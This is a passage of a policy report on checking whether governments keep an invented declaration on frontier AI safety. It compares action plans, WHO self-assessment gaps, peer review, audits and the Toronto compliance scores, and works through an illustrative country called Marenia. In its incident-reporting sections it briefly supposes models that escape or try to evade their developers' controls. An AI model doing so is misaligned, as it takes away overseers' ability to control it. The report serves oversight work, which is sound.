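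The texts of the plans have a similar weakness. In *Measuring the global response to antimicrobial resistance*, Patel and colleagues (2023) used 54 indicators to analyse the governance of 114 countries' responses. The indicators covered policy design, tools for carrying out the policy, and monitoring and evaluation. Countries generally did best on design and worst on monitoring and evaluation. Norway, the United States and Britain were among the highest scorers.

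The analysis relies largely on what governments have written down, so a high score shows that a country has prepared well, not that resistance is falling. Britain's plan for 2019 to 2024, for example, had numerical targets, including a 10% cut in certain drug-resistant infections by 2025. But the country's National Audit Office reported in February 2025 that these infections had risen by 13% since 2018, and that the government had met only one of its five domestic targets, on antibiotics for farm animals.

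The plan was good for monitoring, even though its results were bad. Auditors could state exactly where the government had failed because it had published numbers its results could be checked against. A country that had only promised to "promote responsible use" might have had the same rise in infections and reported progress. Comparisons between countries have to allow for this difference in how precise their plans are, or governments will conclude that vague plans are safer.

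### The Open Government Partnership

Eight governments, including those of Norway, Britain and the United States, founded the Open Government Partnership in 2011. It now has about 75 national members, which promise to be more transparent and to involve the public in their decisions. Canada, Finland, France and the Netherlands joined in its early years, so officials in most of the states known to have signed in Paris have some experience of its methods.

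Members of the Open Government Partnership write their action plans together with civil society groups, traditionally for two years at a time. The standard form has spaces for a lead agency and for milestones with start and end dates. The partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism, which has its own staff and researchers and a panel of outside experts, then reviews each plan. Its reviewers judge how much of a commitment the government has completed and, separately, whether government has become more open as a result.

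The answers to these two questions differ a great deal. In the partnership's figures for roughly its first decade, governments completed or substantially completed about two-thirds of the commitments that reviewers assessed. About one in five of the assessed commitments produced a major or outstanding improvement in openness. Even if all those improvements came from finished or nearly finished commitments, about seven in ten commitments in that group made only a marginal difference or none.

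Timing explains part of the gap, because reviewers usually judge a plan soon after it ends, and some reforms take years to have an effect. The choice of commitments probably explains more. Governments select their own, and a ministry that knows a reviewer will count what it finishes has a good reason to offer something easy to finish, such as a website or a training course.

Britain's plan for 2013 to 2015 included a harder commitment, to create a public register of the people who really own companies. The register needed an act of parliament and applied to millions of businesses. It opened in 2016 and influenced similar laws elsewhere. But for years Companies House, the office that runs it, had very limited powers to check the entries, and some people entered obviously false names. As a result, the public could not rely on the information even though Britain had carried out its commitment.

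This evidence supports a serious objection to the kind of plan this section recommends. A named owner and a fixed date make failure embarrassing, so officials may choose measures they are sure to complete. But the EU record shows that vague plans have not produced bolder measures either. A better remedy than vagueness is to let outsiders propose measures, as the partnership does, and to publish the proposals the government rejected, with its reasons.

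The partnership can declare a member inactive if it repeatedly fails to follow the rules, for example by not submitting a plan. These rules are mostly procedural, so a government can remain in good standing with an unambitious plan. The Paris signatories have slightly less freedom because the declaration fixes the subjects. They cannot leave out whistleblowers, but their commitment could be as small as printing a leaflet about an existing hotline.

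### How a stalled plan looks on paper

A monitor can often spot trouble by reading the plan beside the state budget and the last progress report, before interviewing anyone.

| Failure | Signs in the documents | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | "Within existing resources"; one total for the whole plan; sums that are in the plan but not in the annual budget | Year-end accounts |
| No owner | "Relevant ministries"; several bodies with no lead; a progress report that mentions delays but names nobody | Ministries' own work programmes |
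| Easy measures | Verbs such as "promote" and "explore"; work that began before the plan; nearly everything finished in the first year | The baseline and the rejected proposals |
| No review | No progress report for over a year; measures that disappear between editions | The previous edition of the plan |

None of these signs is proof. A ministry may be able to write a policy "within existing resources", because its officials are already paid. The phrase is more worrying when it is applied to a measure that needs new staff, such as an incident office that answers calls at night.

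Governments also replace hard measures with easier ones after publishing a plan. The EU intended to launch an "Adopt AI" programme in 2021 to help public bodies use AI, but the auditors found that the Commission had launched a study instead. A progress report could truthfully describe such a measure as "under way", so the monitor should compare each entry with the plan's original wording, not with last year's report.

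A measure can also become hard to trace when a government reorganises its strategies. The Netherlands published an action plan for AI in 2019 and, according to the OECD, included updates in broader digital strategies in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Someone who wanted to know what had become of a measure from 2019 might have to search all three later documents, though the change may have been sensible because AI affects most digital policy. A government can prevent this problem by giving every measure a permanent number, which it keeps using even after it abandons the measure.

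A plan's length is a poor sign of its quality. The auditors looked at a research project on security for self-driving cars. Its plan for using the results grew from about eight pages to 47 and then to 117, but the project led to no commercial product. This was a research grant, not a government policy, but a ministry can also produce a long document by reporting on its activities.

### A one-page plan for Marenia

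The plan below covers three of the six commitments and would run from July 2027 to June 2029. It starts from the gaps that Marenia's officials admitted in the questionnaire, including two developers' power to delay publication by 90 days. The dates and costs are invented, and the costs are not estimates for any real country.

**Marenia: action plan on frontier AI safety, 2027 to 2029**

| No. | Measure | Owner | Date (invented) | Cost and budget line (invented) | Indicator, from start to target |
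|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Publication of evaluation findings** | | | | |
| 1 | Publish a policy that defines which findings are sensitive | Director, AI safety institute | 30 September 2027 | €40,000 once; institute, research | No policy → policy published |
| 2 | Remove the 90-day delay from developers' contracts | Chief lawyer, digital ministry | 31 December 2027 | €60,000 once; digital ministry, legal services | Contracts with the delay: 2 → 0 |
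| | **Incident reporting** | | | | |
| 3 | Open a desk for reports of cyber incidents and of models that escape their developer's control | Director, cybersecurity agency | 1 February 2028 | €900,000 a year; agency, new line | No desk → staff answer every test report within 24 hours |
| 4 | Table a bill that obliges developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours | Digital minister | 31 March 2028 | €80,000 once; digital ministry, legislation | No bill → bill tabled |
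| | **Whistleblower channels** | | | | |
| 5 | Table a bill that protects employees and contractors who report systemic AI risks | Employment minister | 30 September 2027 | €70,000 once; employment ministry, legislation | No bill → bill tabled, with both groups covered |
| 6 | Open a confidential channel, once the bill in measure 5 is law | Ombudsman | 1 June 2028 | €450,000 a year; ombudsman, new line | No channel → staff answer every report within three months |

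The national committee checks progress every quarter and reports to parliament by 9 May each year. The report shows each measure's original deadline beside any revised deadline. An owner who misses a deadline explains why in writing within 30 days, and the committee publishes the explanation.

In this invented budget, the plan costs a one-off €250,000, plus €1.35 million in each full year that both new services run. The two services account for nearly all of the cost, so a finance ministry looking for savings would probably start with them. If it cut them, Marenia would have a policy, two revised contracts and two bills, but nobody to respond to reports. The new budget lines would at least make the cut visible.

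The fifth measure settles the dispute between Marenia's ministries over contractors, which the vaguer term "relevant persons" would have hidden. The Paris Declaration, in the copy from the Government of the Netherlands, offers the channels to "employees and other relevant stakeholders", which supports including contractors. The prime minister would have to decide the matter before the government published the plan.

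The order of the measures matters too. An engineer who used the channel before the new law took effect could lose her job, so the sixth measure depends on the fifth. If parliament rejects the bill, the ombudsman should report the channel as blocked rather than open it just to meet the date. The incident desk can start while parliament debates the fourth measure, because developers can report to it voluntarily.

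The main difference between measures 1 and 2 is how difficult they are. The institute can write its own policy within weeks, and the outside reviewer in the model mandate can check that it doesn't define "sensitive" too broadly. Changing the contracts requires the developers' consent, and they could respond by giving the institute less access to their models. The ministry's lawyer might therefore fail through no fault of her own. Parliament would then learn from her written explanation that voluntary access depends on terms the developers will accept, and that the institute may need a legal right to test.

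The bill in the fourth measure covers only serious incidents, but the declaration also mentions "precursor signals of serious harm", which would include near misses, such as a model that tries and fails to evade its developer's controls. Marenia might reasonably begin with serious incidents, because they would be easier to define in law. But it should list near misses in the plan as postponed, with the date on which it will decide whether to cover them.

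## Checking what governments say about themselves

Each May, Marenia's committee will report to parliament on its action plan, and the officials who write the report will mostly describe their own ministries' work. The best evidence on how far to trust such accounts comes from public health, where governments score their own readiness for epidemics and foreign experts have scored many of the same governments on similar scales.

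### Two sets of scores for epidemics

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to maintain the capacity to detect and contain disease outbreaks. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) reports that each state must send the WHO a self-assessment every year. A state can also volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation, ideally every four or five years.

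The WHO introduced the external evaluations in 2016, after review panels on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa found the self-assessments unreliable. A government first scores itself on the evaluators' form and submits the answers. A team of about eight to twelve international experts then spends roughly a week in the country, visiting sites and reviewing the scores with officials in 19 discussions, according to *Joint External Evaluation*. *Governing and Measuring Health Security* reports that more than 100 countries, most of them poor or middle-income, had completed an evaluation by 2021.

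*Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz, 2018) compared self-reported and external scores for 32 countries that had both in the same year. The external scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale, or 20 to 30 points out of 100.

Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour (2019), in *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, found an 18-point gap in 2017 between the average score governments gave themselves (75 out of 100) and the average score evaluators gave them (56). The gap was smallest for ports and border crossings, at 9 points, and largest for the ability to respond to an outbreak, at 30.

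In 2018 the WHO replaced its 256-question questionnaire with a form of 24 indicators. For each indicator, officials choose one of five described levels. That year the average gap between self-scores and external scores was half a point. Self-scores averaged about 53, more than 20 points lower than in 2017, while external scores fell by only about 3. Most of the countries evaluated in 2018 were probably different from those evaluated in 2017, but a different mix of countries should have changed both kinds of score. The new form therefore looks like the main cause of the drop in self-scores.

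The largest comparison suggests that the 2018 result was slightly too favourable. Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, matched 108 external evaluations of 93 states with self-assessments from the same year. Over the whole period, states' self-assessment scores averaged 13.2 points higher than the external scores.

| Period | Self-assessment form | Evaluations | Average gap, out of 100 |
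|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | Original questionnaire | 52 | 20 |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | First five-level form | 31 | 8 |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | Second five-level form | 3 | Slightly wider, but too few cases to interpret |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | Second five-level form | 22 | 6 |

The gap ranged from 8 points in Europe to almost 23 in South-East Asia. Timing explains part of this difference, since 70% of the South-East Asian evaluations date from the first period, compared with only a third of the European ones. The two scores differed most for states in the middle of the scale. These states usually have a system that partly works, which leaves room for officials and evaluators to disagree. They have little to disagree about in a state near the bottom.

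In the latest period, 25 of the 28 indicators shared by the two forms showed no statistically significant gap, but with only 22 evaluations, a real gap could easily fail to reach significance. Bishowkarma and colleagues also work for the WHO, which designed both forms.

### Flattery, dates or different questions

Different dates can explain little of this, because the main comparisons paired scores from the same calendar year. Two scores could still be eleven months apart, and a law could take effect in that time, but this could hardly explain a difference of 20 points across dozens of countries.

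Much more of the gap arose because officials and evaluators were answering different questions. The original questionnaire did not use the evaluators' five levels, so some of the early gap came from converting one scale into another. Bishowkarma and colleagues also suggest that officials sometimes gave themselves credit because a capacity existed, while the evaluators wanted to see it work.

In *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, Tsai and Turbat (2020) tried to test whether governments exaggerate when they evaluate themselves. They reasoned that a free press makes exaggeration riskier, so if governments were exaggerating, freer countries should have smaller gaps between their own evaluations and external ones. Among 74 countries, the freer ones more often had large gaps. After the researchers adjusted for human development (a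 UN index of health, education and income), civil liberties made no clear difference, but more developed countries had about three times the odds of an above-average gap.

Tsai and Turbat concluded that highly developed countries mostly interpreted the standards differently. But their study had no data on how officials read the questions, and rich countries may instead have been protecting their national pride. The link with wealth is also doubtful, because in the larger comparison high-income and low-income countries had almost the same gap, about 11 points, and lower-middle-income countries had the widest.

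Tsai and Turbat also found that most countries lowered their self-scores between 2016 and 2017, after the evaluators had started their visits but before the form changed. Officials may have learned the standard from the visits, or they may have exaggerated less because they expected to be checked. Tsai and Turbat also mention a third possibility, that preparedness had lost funding. Either of the first two explanations would be a good argument for external review.

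If governments had honestly misunderstood the questions, some of their scores should have been too high and others too low. In 2017 the average self-score was higher than the external score for all 13 capacities, while in 2018 it ranged from 5 points below to 6 points above. Governments may have inflated their 2017 scores deliberately, but the form may also have been lenient, giving every government credit for having something on paper. The clearer form probably accounts for most of the improvement, and nobody has shown how much of the original gap was deliberate.

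The external scores can also be unreliable, because the evaluators read the government's own scores before they arrive and discuss them with their hosts, which may pull their judgement towards the official one. Studies of COVID-19 found no clear link between either set of scores and how well countries came through the pandemic. However, *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research on 2010 to 2016 in which 10% higher capacity scores were associated with 14% to 20% fewer disease events that crossed borders. This is only a correlation, and richer countries may have both better scores and better hospitals.

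Experience with self-assessment in health suggests treating a government's self-score on frontier AI as an upper estimate. The twelve-question module for the Paris Declaration already describes what each answer means, so the gap between self-scores and outside scores might be closer to 8 points than to 20. But the WHO had been collecting self-assessments for eight years before it added such descriptions, and nobody has yet tested an AI form with a real ministry.

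### Documents and drills

The cheapest check is to make officials produce their evidence before they settle on a score. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how Sierra Leone does this for health in a yearly workshop of two or three days. Officials responsible for human health, animal health, the environment and national security meet in small groups to discuss what has changed on each indicator and what evidence supports the score. Each group then defends its scores before all the participants, who have to agree on them and have little reason to protect another sector's exaggerations.

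The same format would suit the six commitments. It would expose a dispute like the one between Marenia's ministries over contractors before the form reached a reviewer.

An outside reviewer can go through the same documents in a fixed order. The official gazette shows whether a law has taken effect. The budget and staff list show whether the office that applies it has money and employees, but not whether the office does its job.

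The WHO uses exercises and after-action reviews to test whether a capacity works in practice. *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security* separates these from assessments of whether the capacity exists. A reviewer of AI commitments could warn only the director of the responsible desk, send the desk a fictional incident report on a Saturday night, and time the reply. After a real incident, the reviewer could reconstruct who told whom and when.

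### Review by other governments

The Paris signatories could copy the health evaluations on a smaller scale. Two officials from other signatory states and one independent expert might read a government's answers, spend three days with its ministries and publish their own scores. Officials who run such systems at home know their weak points. A Finnish employment lawyer, for instance, would know to ask a Canadian counterpart whether contractors count as employees.

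The main weakness of peer reviews is that reviewers may go easy on a government that will review them next year. The signatories can reduce this risk by never letting two states review each other and by publishing the reviewers' scores beside the government's own. The reviews would also need a funder. The WHO relied on the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation for the administrative costs of its evaluations, while the Paris Declaration has neither a secretariat nor a budget.

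Peer review of money laundering controls is harsher. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, issues non-treaty recommendations and sends assessors from other countries to check whether countries follow them. They grade each country separately on whether it has the required laws and whether those laws work. A country with serious failings can end up on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of it. A bad review under the Paris Declaration would have no such consequence, so a government could ignore it and suffer only some embarrassment.

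### What the European auditors examined

National audit offices have two advantages over foreign reviewers: a legal right to see documents and a permanent staff. They can also work together, as twelve did on the comparative audit that linked clear ownership to action. The twelve were from Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Israel's office coordinated the work, and EUROSAI, their umbrella organisation, published the full results in March 2026 as *Parallel Audit on AI*.

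The offices voted to examine nine topics: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, the state of government data, government projects, staff and skills, and language technology. Each topic had yes-or-no questions, requests for figures and open questions. The coordinators grouped the open answers under common terms to compare them. Some offices did not get answers to every question.

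All the countries reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines on using AI. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Every country was short of AI experts and relied on outside companies for some of its cloud computing. Governments often promised ethical AI in principle but had no consistent way of testing for it. They were starting projects faster than they could show whether the projects worked, and they tended to measure efficiency more than quality or risk.

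As in the health results, setting up an institution, such as an oversight body, is easier than getting it to produce something, such as guidelines. But much of this comparison rests on what governments told their auditors. When the auditors write that a country "reported" an oversight body, they have not necessarily checked what it does.

The audit barely covers frontier AI. Its nine topics concern how ready governments are for AI and how they use it themselves. The chapter on regulation covers the EU AI Act, but none of the topics is the testing of the most capable models, incidents in which a model escapes control, or whistleblower protection. A government could do well in the audit without having carried out any of the six commitments. Of the audit's participants, only France is on either list of Paris signatories.

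The method is still worth borrowing. Twelve audit offices put a common set of questions to their governments despite having different legal powers, and the Paris signatories' audit offices could do the same with the twelve questions in the questionnaire module. Norway's office would have earlier work to build on, because one of its auditors presented an audit of AI in the country's central government to the group. Speed is a bigger problem, since the project took from May 2024 to December 2025. At that pace, some findings on frontier AI would be out of date before auditors had finished checking them.

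### Parliaments, information requests and insiders

A member of parliament can ask a minister in writing how many whistleblower reports the confidential channel has received. Asking takes little effort, and the answer puts a figure on the record that the minister will find awkward to revise later. A committee inquiry can go further by questioning the officials who filled in the questionnaire and asking developers whether the government's account matches their experience. An inquiry works best just after the government's yearly report, when members have specific claims to test. However, the government's supporters often hold a majority on the committee and may choose to investigate something else.

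Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request information from public bodies. In Britain, a public body normally has 20 working days to reply. The British law covers the AI Security Institute because it is part of a ministry, but does not cover the signals intelligence agency GCHQ or its National Cyber Security Centre, which receives reports of cyber incidents. A monitor could therefore ask how many models the institute had tested, but might get nothing about incidents. Norwegian agencies publish registers of their correspondence, so a monitor there could look for letters between a ministry and a developer before deciding what to request.

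Governments that refuse to release documents will often still provide numbers. An institute can withhold a test report on the ground that it would help attackers, but it will find it hard to give that reason for withholding the number of reports it completed last year. The monitor can also ask two governments the same question and compare their answers. If Canada says that it sent France four incident reports and France says that it received one, at least one of those counts is wrong.

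Officials inside a ministry sometimes know that its published answers are false, and one of them may tell a journalist or an auditor. No other check can reveal a fraud that the documents were written to hide. But monitors cannot schedule leaks, and the absence of a leak is not evidence that the answers are accurate. An official may also know only some of the facts, or have a quarrel with the minister. A monitor should treat a tip as a reason to request a particular document and should publish nothing that could identify the source.

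### When the evidence is secret

Some of the most important evidence will be classified. ABC Color reported that the evaluations planned under the Paris Declaration are to pay special attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. A detailed account of how a model helped with any of these could be useful to an attacker.

A monitor can still learn a good deal about how the government handles such material without seeing what is in it.

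| Fact to confirm | Evidence | Who can confirm it | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure exists | The written procedure | National audit office | Its date and the office that owns it |
| Staff use it | A numbered log | Oversight body with security clearances | Number of entries every six months |
| Reports arrive on time | Times of discovery and of report | The same oversight body | Median and slowest times |
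| Two states exchanged reports | The logs of both | A cleared reviewer in each state | Whether the totals agree |
| The institute withheld only sensitive findings | The findings themselves | Cleared specialist from outside the institute | How many the specialist read, and how many the institute should have published |

The third line requires both the median and the slowest time because either can mislead alone. Five reports that took 6, 10, 20, 40 and 400 hours have a median of 20 hours, well within a 72-hour limit, although the slowest took more than two weeks. The developer usually supplies the time of discovery and has a reason to report a later one. A reviewer with the legal power to do so should compare that time with the developer's internal messages.

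For withheld findings, a sample may be enough if the reviewer chooses it at random. Suppose an institute has withheld ten findings, three of them only because they were embarrassing. A reviewer who reads three of the ten has a 71% chance of finding at least one of the embarrassing ones:

1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8) ≈ 0.71

With a sample of five, the chance is about 92%. If the institute picks the sample, these figures mean nothing.

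An office could also tamper with its log before a review. To make this harder, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each month, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but a cleared reviewer can later check that the log matches it. This would expose rewritten entries, but not incidents the office never logged.

Reviewers from other states need a legal way to obtain secret material, and some governments are starting to create one. Once in force, a security agreement between Canada and France will make it easier for them to exchange classified information, including on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney deepens partnership with France* (2026). Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated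 evaluations, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so Canada is the only member among the six states known for certain to be Paris signatories.

Neither arrangement mentions checking compliance with the Paris Declaration. A state also usually needs the sender's consent to publish any classified material it receives. A Canadian reviewer who thought France had hidden an embarrassing result might therefore be unable to say so. The two governments could deal with this by agreeing beforehand on a sentence that the reviewer may publish in any event, such as "I read five of the ten withheld findings, and two of them were not sensitive."

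The public could not tell from any of this whether the tests were any good. Specialists with security clearance could give an opinion, but the public would have to take it on trust.

### Marenia's scores and the reviewers'

In this invented example, Marenia's ministries score themselves on 9 May 2028, nearly a year into the action plan. Two officials from other states and an independent expert visit later that month. Both sides use five levels:

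1. No measure exists.
2. A public document names a measure and gives a date.
3. The measure is in force.
4. Records show that staff use it.
5. An outside check has found that it works.

| Commitment | Self-score | External score | Gap | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework | 4 | 3 | 1 | The institute attends international meetings but has released no test method |
| Evaluation findings | 4 | 3 | 1 | A publication policy is in force, but the institute has withheld all ten findings since it began |
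| Standards and oversight | 3 | 1 | 2 | The ministry relies on a product-safety law that may not cover AI models |
| Large-scale damage | 2 | 2 | 0 | Both sides cite a review of liability law due in 2029 |
| Incident reporting | 5 | 4 | 1 | The desk passed its own drills but took 40 hours to answer the reviewers' weekend test |
| Whistleblower channels | 2 | 3 | −1 | The new law took effect and the channel opened on 15 May |

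The gap is the self-score minus the external score. The six gaps add up to 4, so the average is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67 of a level. The health studies multiply each level by 20 to get a score out of 100, so Marenia's average gap is 13.3 points on that scale.

This average measures how well the government reports, so it doesn't break the rule against adding firm promises and acknowledgements into one total. A government that had done nothing and admitted it would have an average gap of zero.

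The reviewers should first account for differences in dates. Marenia underrated itself on whistleblowers only because its officials filled in the form six days before the channel opened. On the day of the visit they would have answered 3, which would remove the gap. The average would then rise to 5 ÷ 6, or 16.7 points, because the negative gap had been offsetting part of the others.

The reviewers should then turn to the dispute over the product-safety law, which lets an authority demand "technical documents" about any product. They should ask whether the authority has ever used this power on a developer and, if not, whether the government's lawyers will state in writing that a frontier model is a product. If the lawyers do, and the reviewers accept the argument, the external score becomes 3 and the average gap falls to 3 ÷ 6, or 10 points. Because there are only six scores, one legal opinion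 can change the result by more than a third.

Three gaps of one level remain. The cybersecurity agency can close its own by putting someone on duty at weekends. The other two come from the safety institute. The model mandate bars the institute from rating its own work, so the reviewers should ask who chose those scores. They should also ask a cleared specialist to pick five of the ten withheld findings and read them. If the institute gives itself another 4 in May 2029 and still has no publication, it is unlikely that its staff misunderstood the question.

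## Scoring governments from outside

The reviewers who visited Marenia came by invitation and had the government's own answers. Most outside scorers have neither advantage. They work from laws, budgets, speeches and press reports, so a government can't stop them by refusing to take part. But they can only score what they find, which may differ a good deal from what the government has done.

The longest-running example is at the University of Toronto. Unpaid scholars, students and professionals there have scored G7 members since 1996, and G20 members since the first summit in 2008, on how well they keep their leaders' promises. Those promises are political, like the ones in the Paris Declaration, so the method is easy to apply to that declaration too.

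### How the Toronto groups work

Analysts first count the promises in a summit text, using five tests from the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A commitment must be distinct from the others in the text, precise enough to measure, politically binding, about the future, and about what the members themselves will do. The last test would exclude most of September's Call for Control, which is mostly requests to companies.

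Lists of verbs often settle whether a sentence is a commitment, but some cases still require judgement. "Commit", "agree" and "pledge" count, while "note", "welcome" and "recognize the importance" do not. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, scored a sentence that begins "We recognize the need for" cuts in greenhouse gases, so they might also have counted the Paris Declaration's sentence on large-scale damage, which uses the same verb.

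The Toronto group can't score every commitment, so it scored 13 of the 174 that G20 leaders made in Rio in November 2024. It looked for a spread of subjects, the host's priorities and comparability with other summits. Performance also had to be measurable, and members had to be able to comply to some degree within a year. The one-year requirement suits an annual report but tends to exclude slow work such as a new liability law.

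Each member then gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. A formula turns the average score, S, into a percentage, P:

P = 50 × (S + 1)

This percentage is easy to misread as the share of promises kept, because a government that has started on every promise but finished none gets 50%, the same as one that has kept half and broken the rest.

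The evidence period starts the day after the summit. An interim report covers the first months, and a final report covers most of the period until the next summit. Reports sometimes leave the closing date unclear. The Rio report gives 5 November 2025 on its cover but 20 August in its introduction, so a reader can't tell whether a law passed in September counted.

Anyone, including a government, can send the groups evidence they have missed, and the groups may change a score in response. They keep all this feedback anonymous, which protects an official who reports her own ministry's failure but would also hide a ministry that had lobbied for a better score. A monitor could keep the names secret and still publish each changed score beside the document that led to the change.

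Governments have some reason to lobby. The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) opens with a quotation that cites Toronto's figure of 87% for Germany and adds that the country "comes off pretty well".

### The promise that everybody kept

In New Delhi in September 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Their stated aims were to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and mitigate its risks.

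Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report*, covered the period to 19 May 2024. They gave 18 of the 20 members +1 and the other two, Argentina and Mexico, 0:

(18 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 20 = 0.90

50 × (0.90 + 1) = 95%

Five months of further evidence went into Raina and Batra's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), in which all 20 members have +1:

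(20 × 1) ÷ 20 = 1.00

50 × (1.00 + 1) = 100%

By this measure Russia, China, the United States and the European Union all have the same perfect record.

The analysts' guidelines explain how that happened. A member could "promote" cooperation without starting a new initiative, and a spoken affirmation could count as an action. Full marks required both cooperation and discussion of governance. Because the guidelines count such discussion as a form of cooperation, a member could meet both requirements with one suitable meeting, without showing that it had reduced any risk.

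In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. The interim report counts Argentina's agreement to this resolution as "strong action" to promote cooperation. But every state in the G20 belongs to the UN, and none blocked the consensus, so they could all claim the same credit, and it was practically impossible for any of them to score −1.

Argentina's rise from 0 to +1 is also odd, because two of the items added in the final report fall inside the interim window. On 2 May 2024 Argentina joined a group of countries that support the Hiroshima process, and on 17 May the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention. Part of the improvement from 95% to 100% therefore reflects earlier events that the analysts found only later. Even the 0 was debatable, since the interim report already listed an October 2023 conference on regional rules for AI, which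 sounds much like a discussion of international governance.

Such a broad promise produces high marks because a large government does so many things that might count. Suppose its officials attend 30 international meetings on AI in a year, and each has only a one-in-ten chance of passing the test. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one meeting passes is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

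Vaguely worded promises can still score badly. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave a promise to "foster a common understanding" of transnational repression (governments' persecution of their critics abroad) an average of only +0.13, with −1 for France, Germany and Italy. Presumably analysts had much less activity to choose from. The lowest average, −0.38 or 31%, went to a specific promise, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals.

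John Kirton, who directs the research groups, has proposed a correction for undemanding promises. In a part of the manual dated March 2026, he halves the score of any commitment with a weak verb, such as "continue" or "sustain". Halfway through the year after the Kananaskis summit, G7 members' average over 20 commitments was 75%. The 12 with strong verbs averaged 78%, and the other eight averaged 35% after halving:

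0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 35 ≈ 61%

The manual then compares 78% with 35% and concludes that members comply far better with ambitious promises. This comparison is mistaken because only the 35% figure has been halved. Before the adjustment, the weak promises must have averaged about 70%, since (75 − 0.6 × 78) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 70.5. That is about eight points below the average for ambitious promises.

The correction wouldn't have changed the New Delhi result either, because the manual lists "promote" as a strong verb, even though a promise that uses it can still be imprecise.

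### The newest scores on AI

The latest G7 results are from June 2026. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gives the results for the year before. The G20 Rio report of November 2025 contains no AI commitment, so the table shows the closest subject.

| Summit | Promise | Members below +1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Apulia, June 2024 | Ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | France | +0.88 (94%) |
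| G7 Kananaskis, June 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | Japan, US | +0.75 (88%) |
| G7 Kananaskis, June 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | Japan, UK | +0.75 (88%) |
| G20 Rio, November 2024 | Work with digital platforms on transparency and responsibility | Eight of 21, with Mexico at −1 | +0.57 (79%) |

None of these promises concerns the safety of frontier models. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the discussions in Kananaskis, so there was little on that subject to score.

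It also matters which commitments are scored. Scott reports in *G7 France* that AI accounted for over 85% of 33 technology commitments in 2024 and just over 67% of 70 in 2025. The Toronto group scored one of the roughly 28 AI commitments from 2024 and two of the roughly 47 from 2025. The two 2025 scores, both 88%, don't show how governments treated the other 45 or so commitments from that year.

The next G20 results may be no more informative, because the G20 Research Group considers most of the 195 commitments from the 2025 Johannesburg summit weak. They are largely promises to carry on as before.

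The analysts do give low marks. The American score for the Apulia commitments fell from 95% in December 2024 to 75% in May 2025, a period in which the administration changed, and the United States came last on the Rio commitments with 27%. The high marks on AI therefore seem to come from how the promises were worded and which were selected, not from a reluctance to criticise governments.

### Country indices

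Indices score governments against their makers' own list of what good AI policy contains, so they can cover countries that have signed no commitments. Two of the best-known indices include very little on frontier models.

The AI and Democratic Values Index comes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington. Its recent editions have twelve questions, each worth one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly". They cover topics such as public participation in AI policy, independent oversight and a legal right to algorithmic transparency. Several come in pairs, with one question on whether a country has endorsed a text, such as the OECD's AI principles, and another on whether the country is implementing it.

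Because the questions carry equal weight, a government earns as much for endorsing a text as for carrying it out. A government that signed the OECD principles in 2019 also keeps its point every year without doing anything more. This scoring is unsuitable for a monitor of declarations, which has to track what governments do after they sign. Only the question on independent oversight comes close to the six commitments, and a data protection authority that has never examined a frontier model might satisfy it.

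The Global Index on Responsible AI is much larger. Its first edition, in 2024, covered 138 countries and 19 subjects, including gender equality, labour protection and public procurement. Researchers looked for three kinds of evidence on each subject: official frameworks such as laws and strategies, government actions, and work by universities, companies and civil society. The first two carry more weight in the scores than the third.

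Separating frameworks from actions is worth copying, because it stops a government from getting full marks for a strategy that nobody applies. The third kind of evidence is less suitable, because Norway's score can rise when a university in Oslo starts an AI safety project, even if the Norwegian government has done nothing. One of the 19 subjects is safety, accuracy and reliability, but it covers AI systems in general, so a rule on medical software could satisfy it. The evidence also ends in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit.

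A high rank in either index is therefore weak evidence that a country has carried out the Paris Declaration. The indices are more useful as a source of documents, since their researchers have already collected laws and strategies from dozens of countries.

### What studies of companies offer

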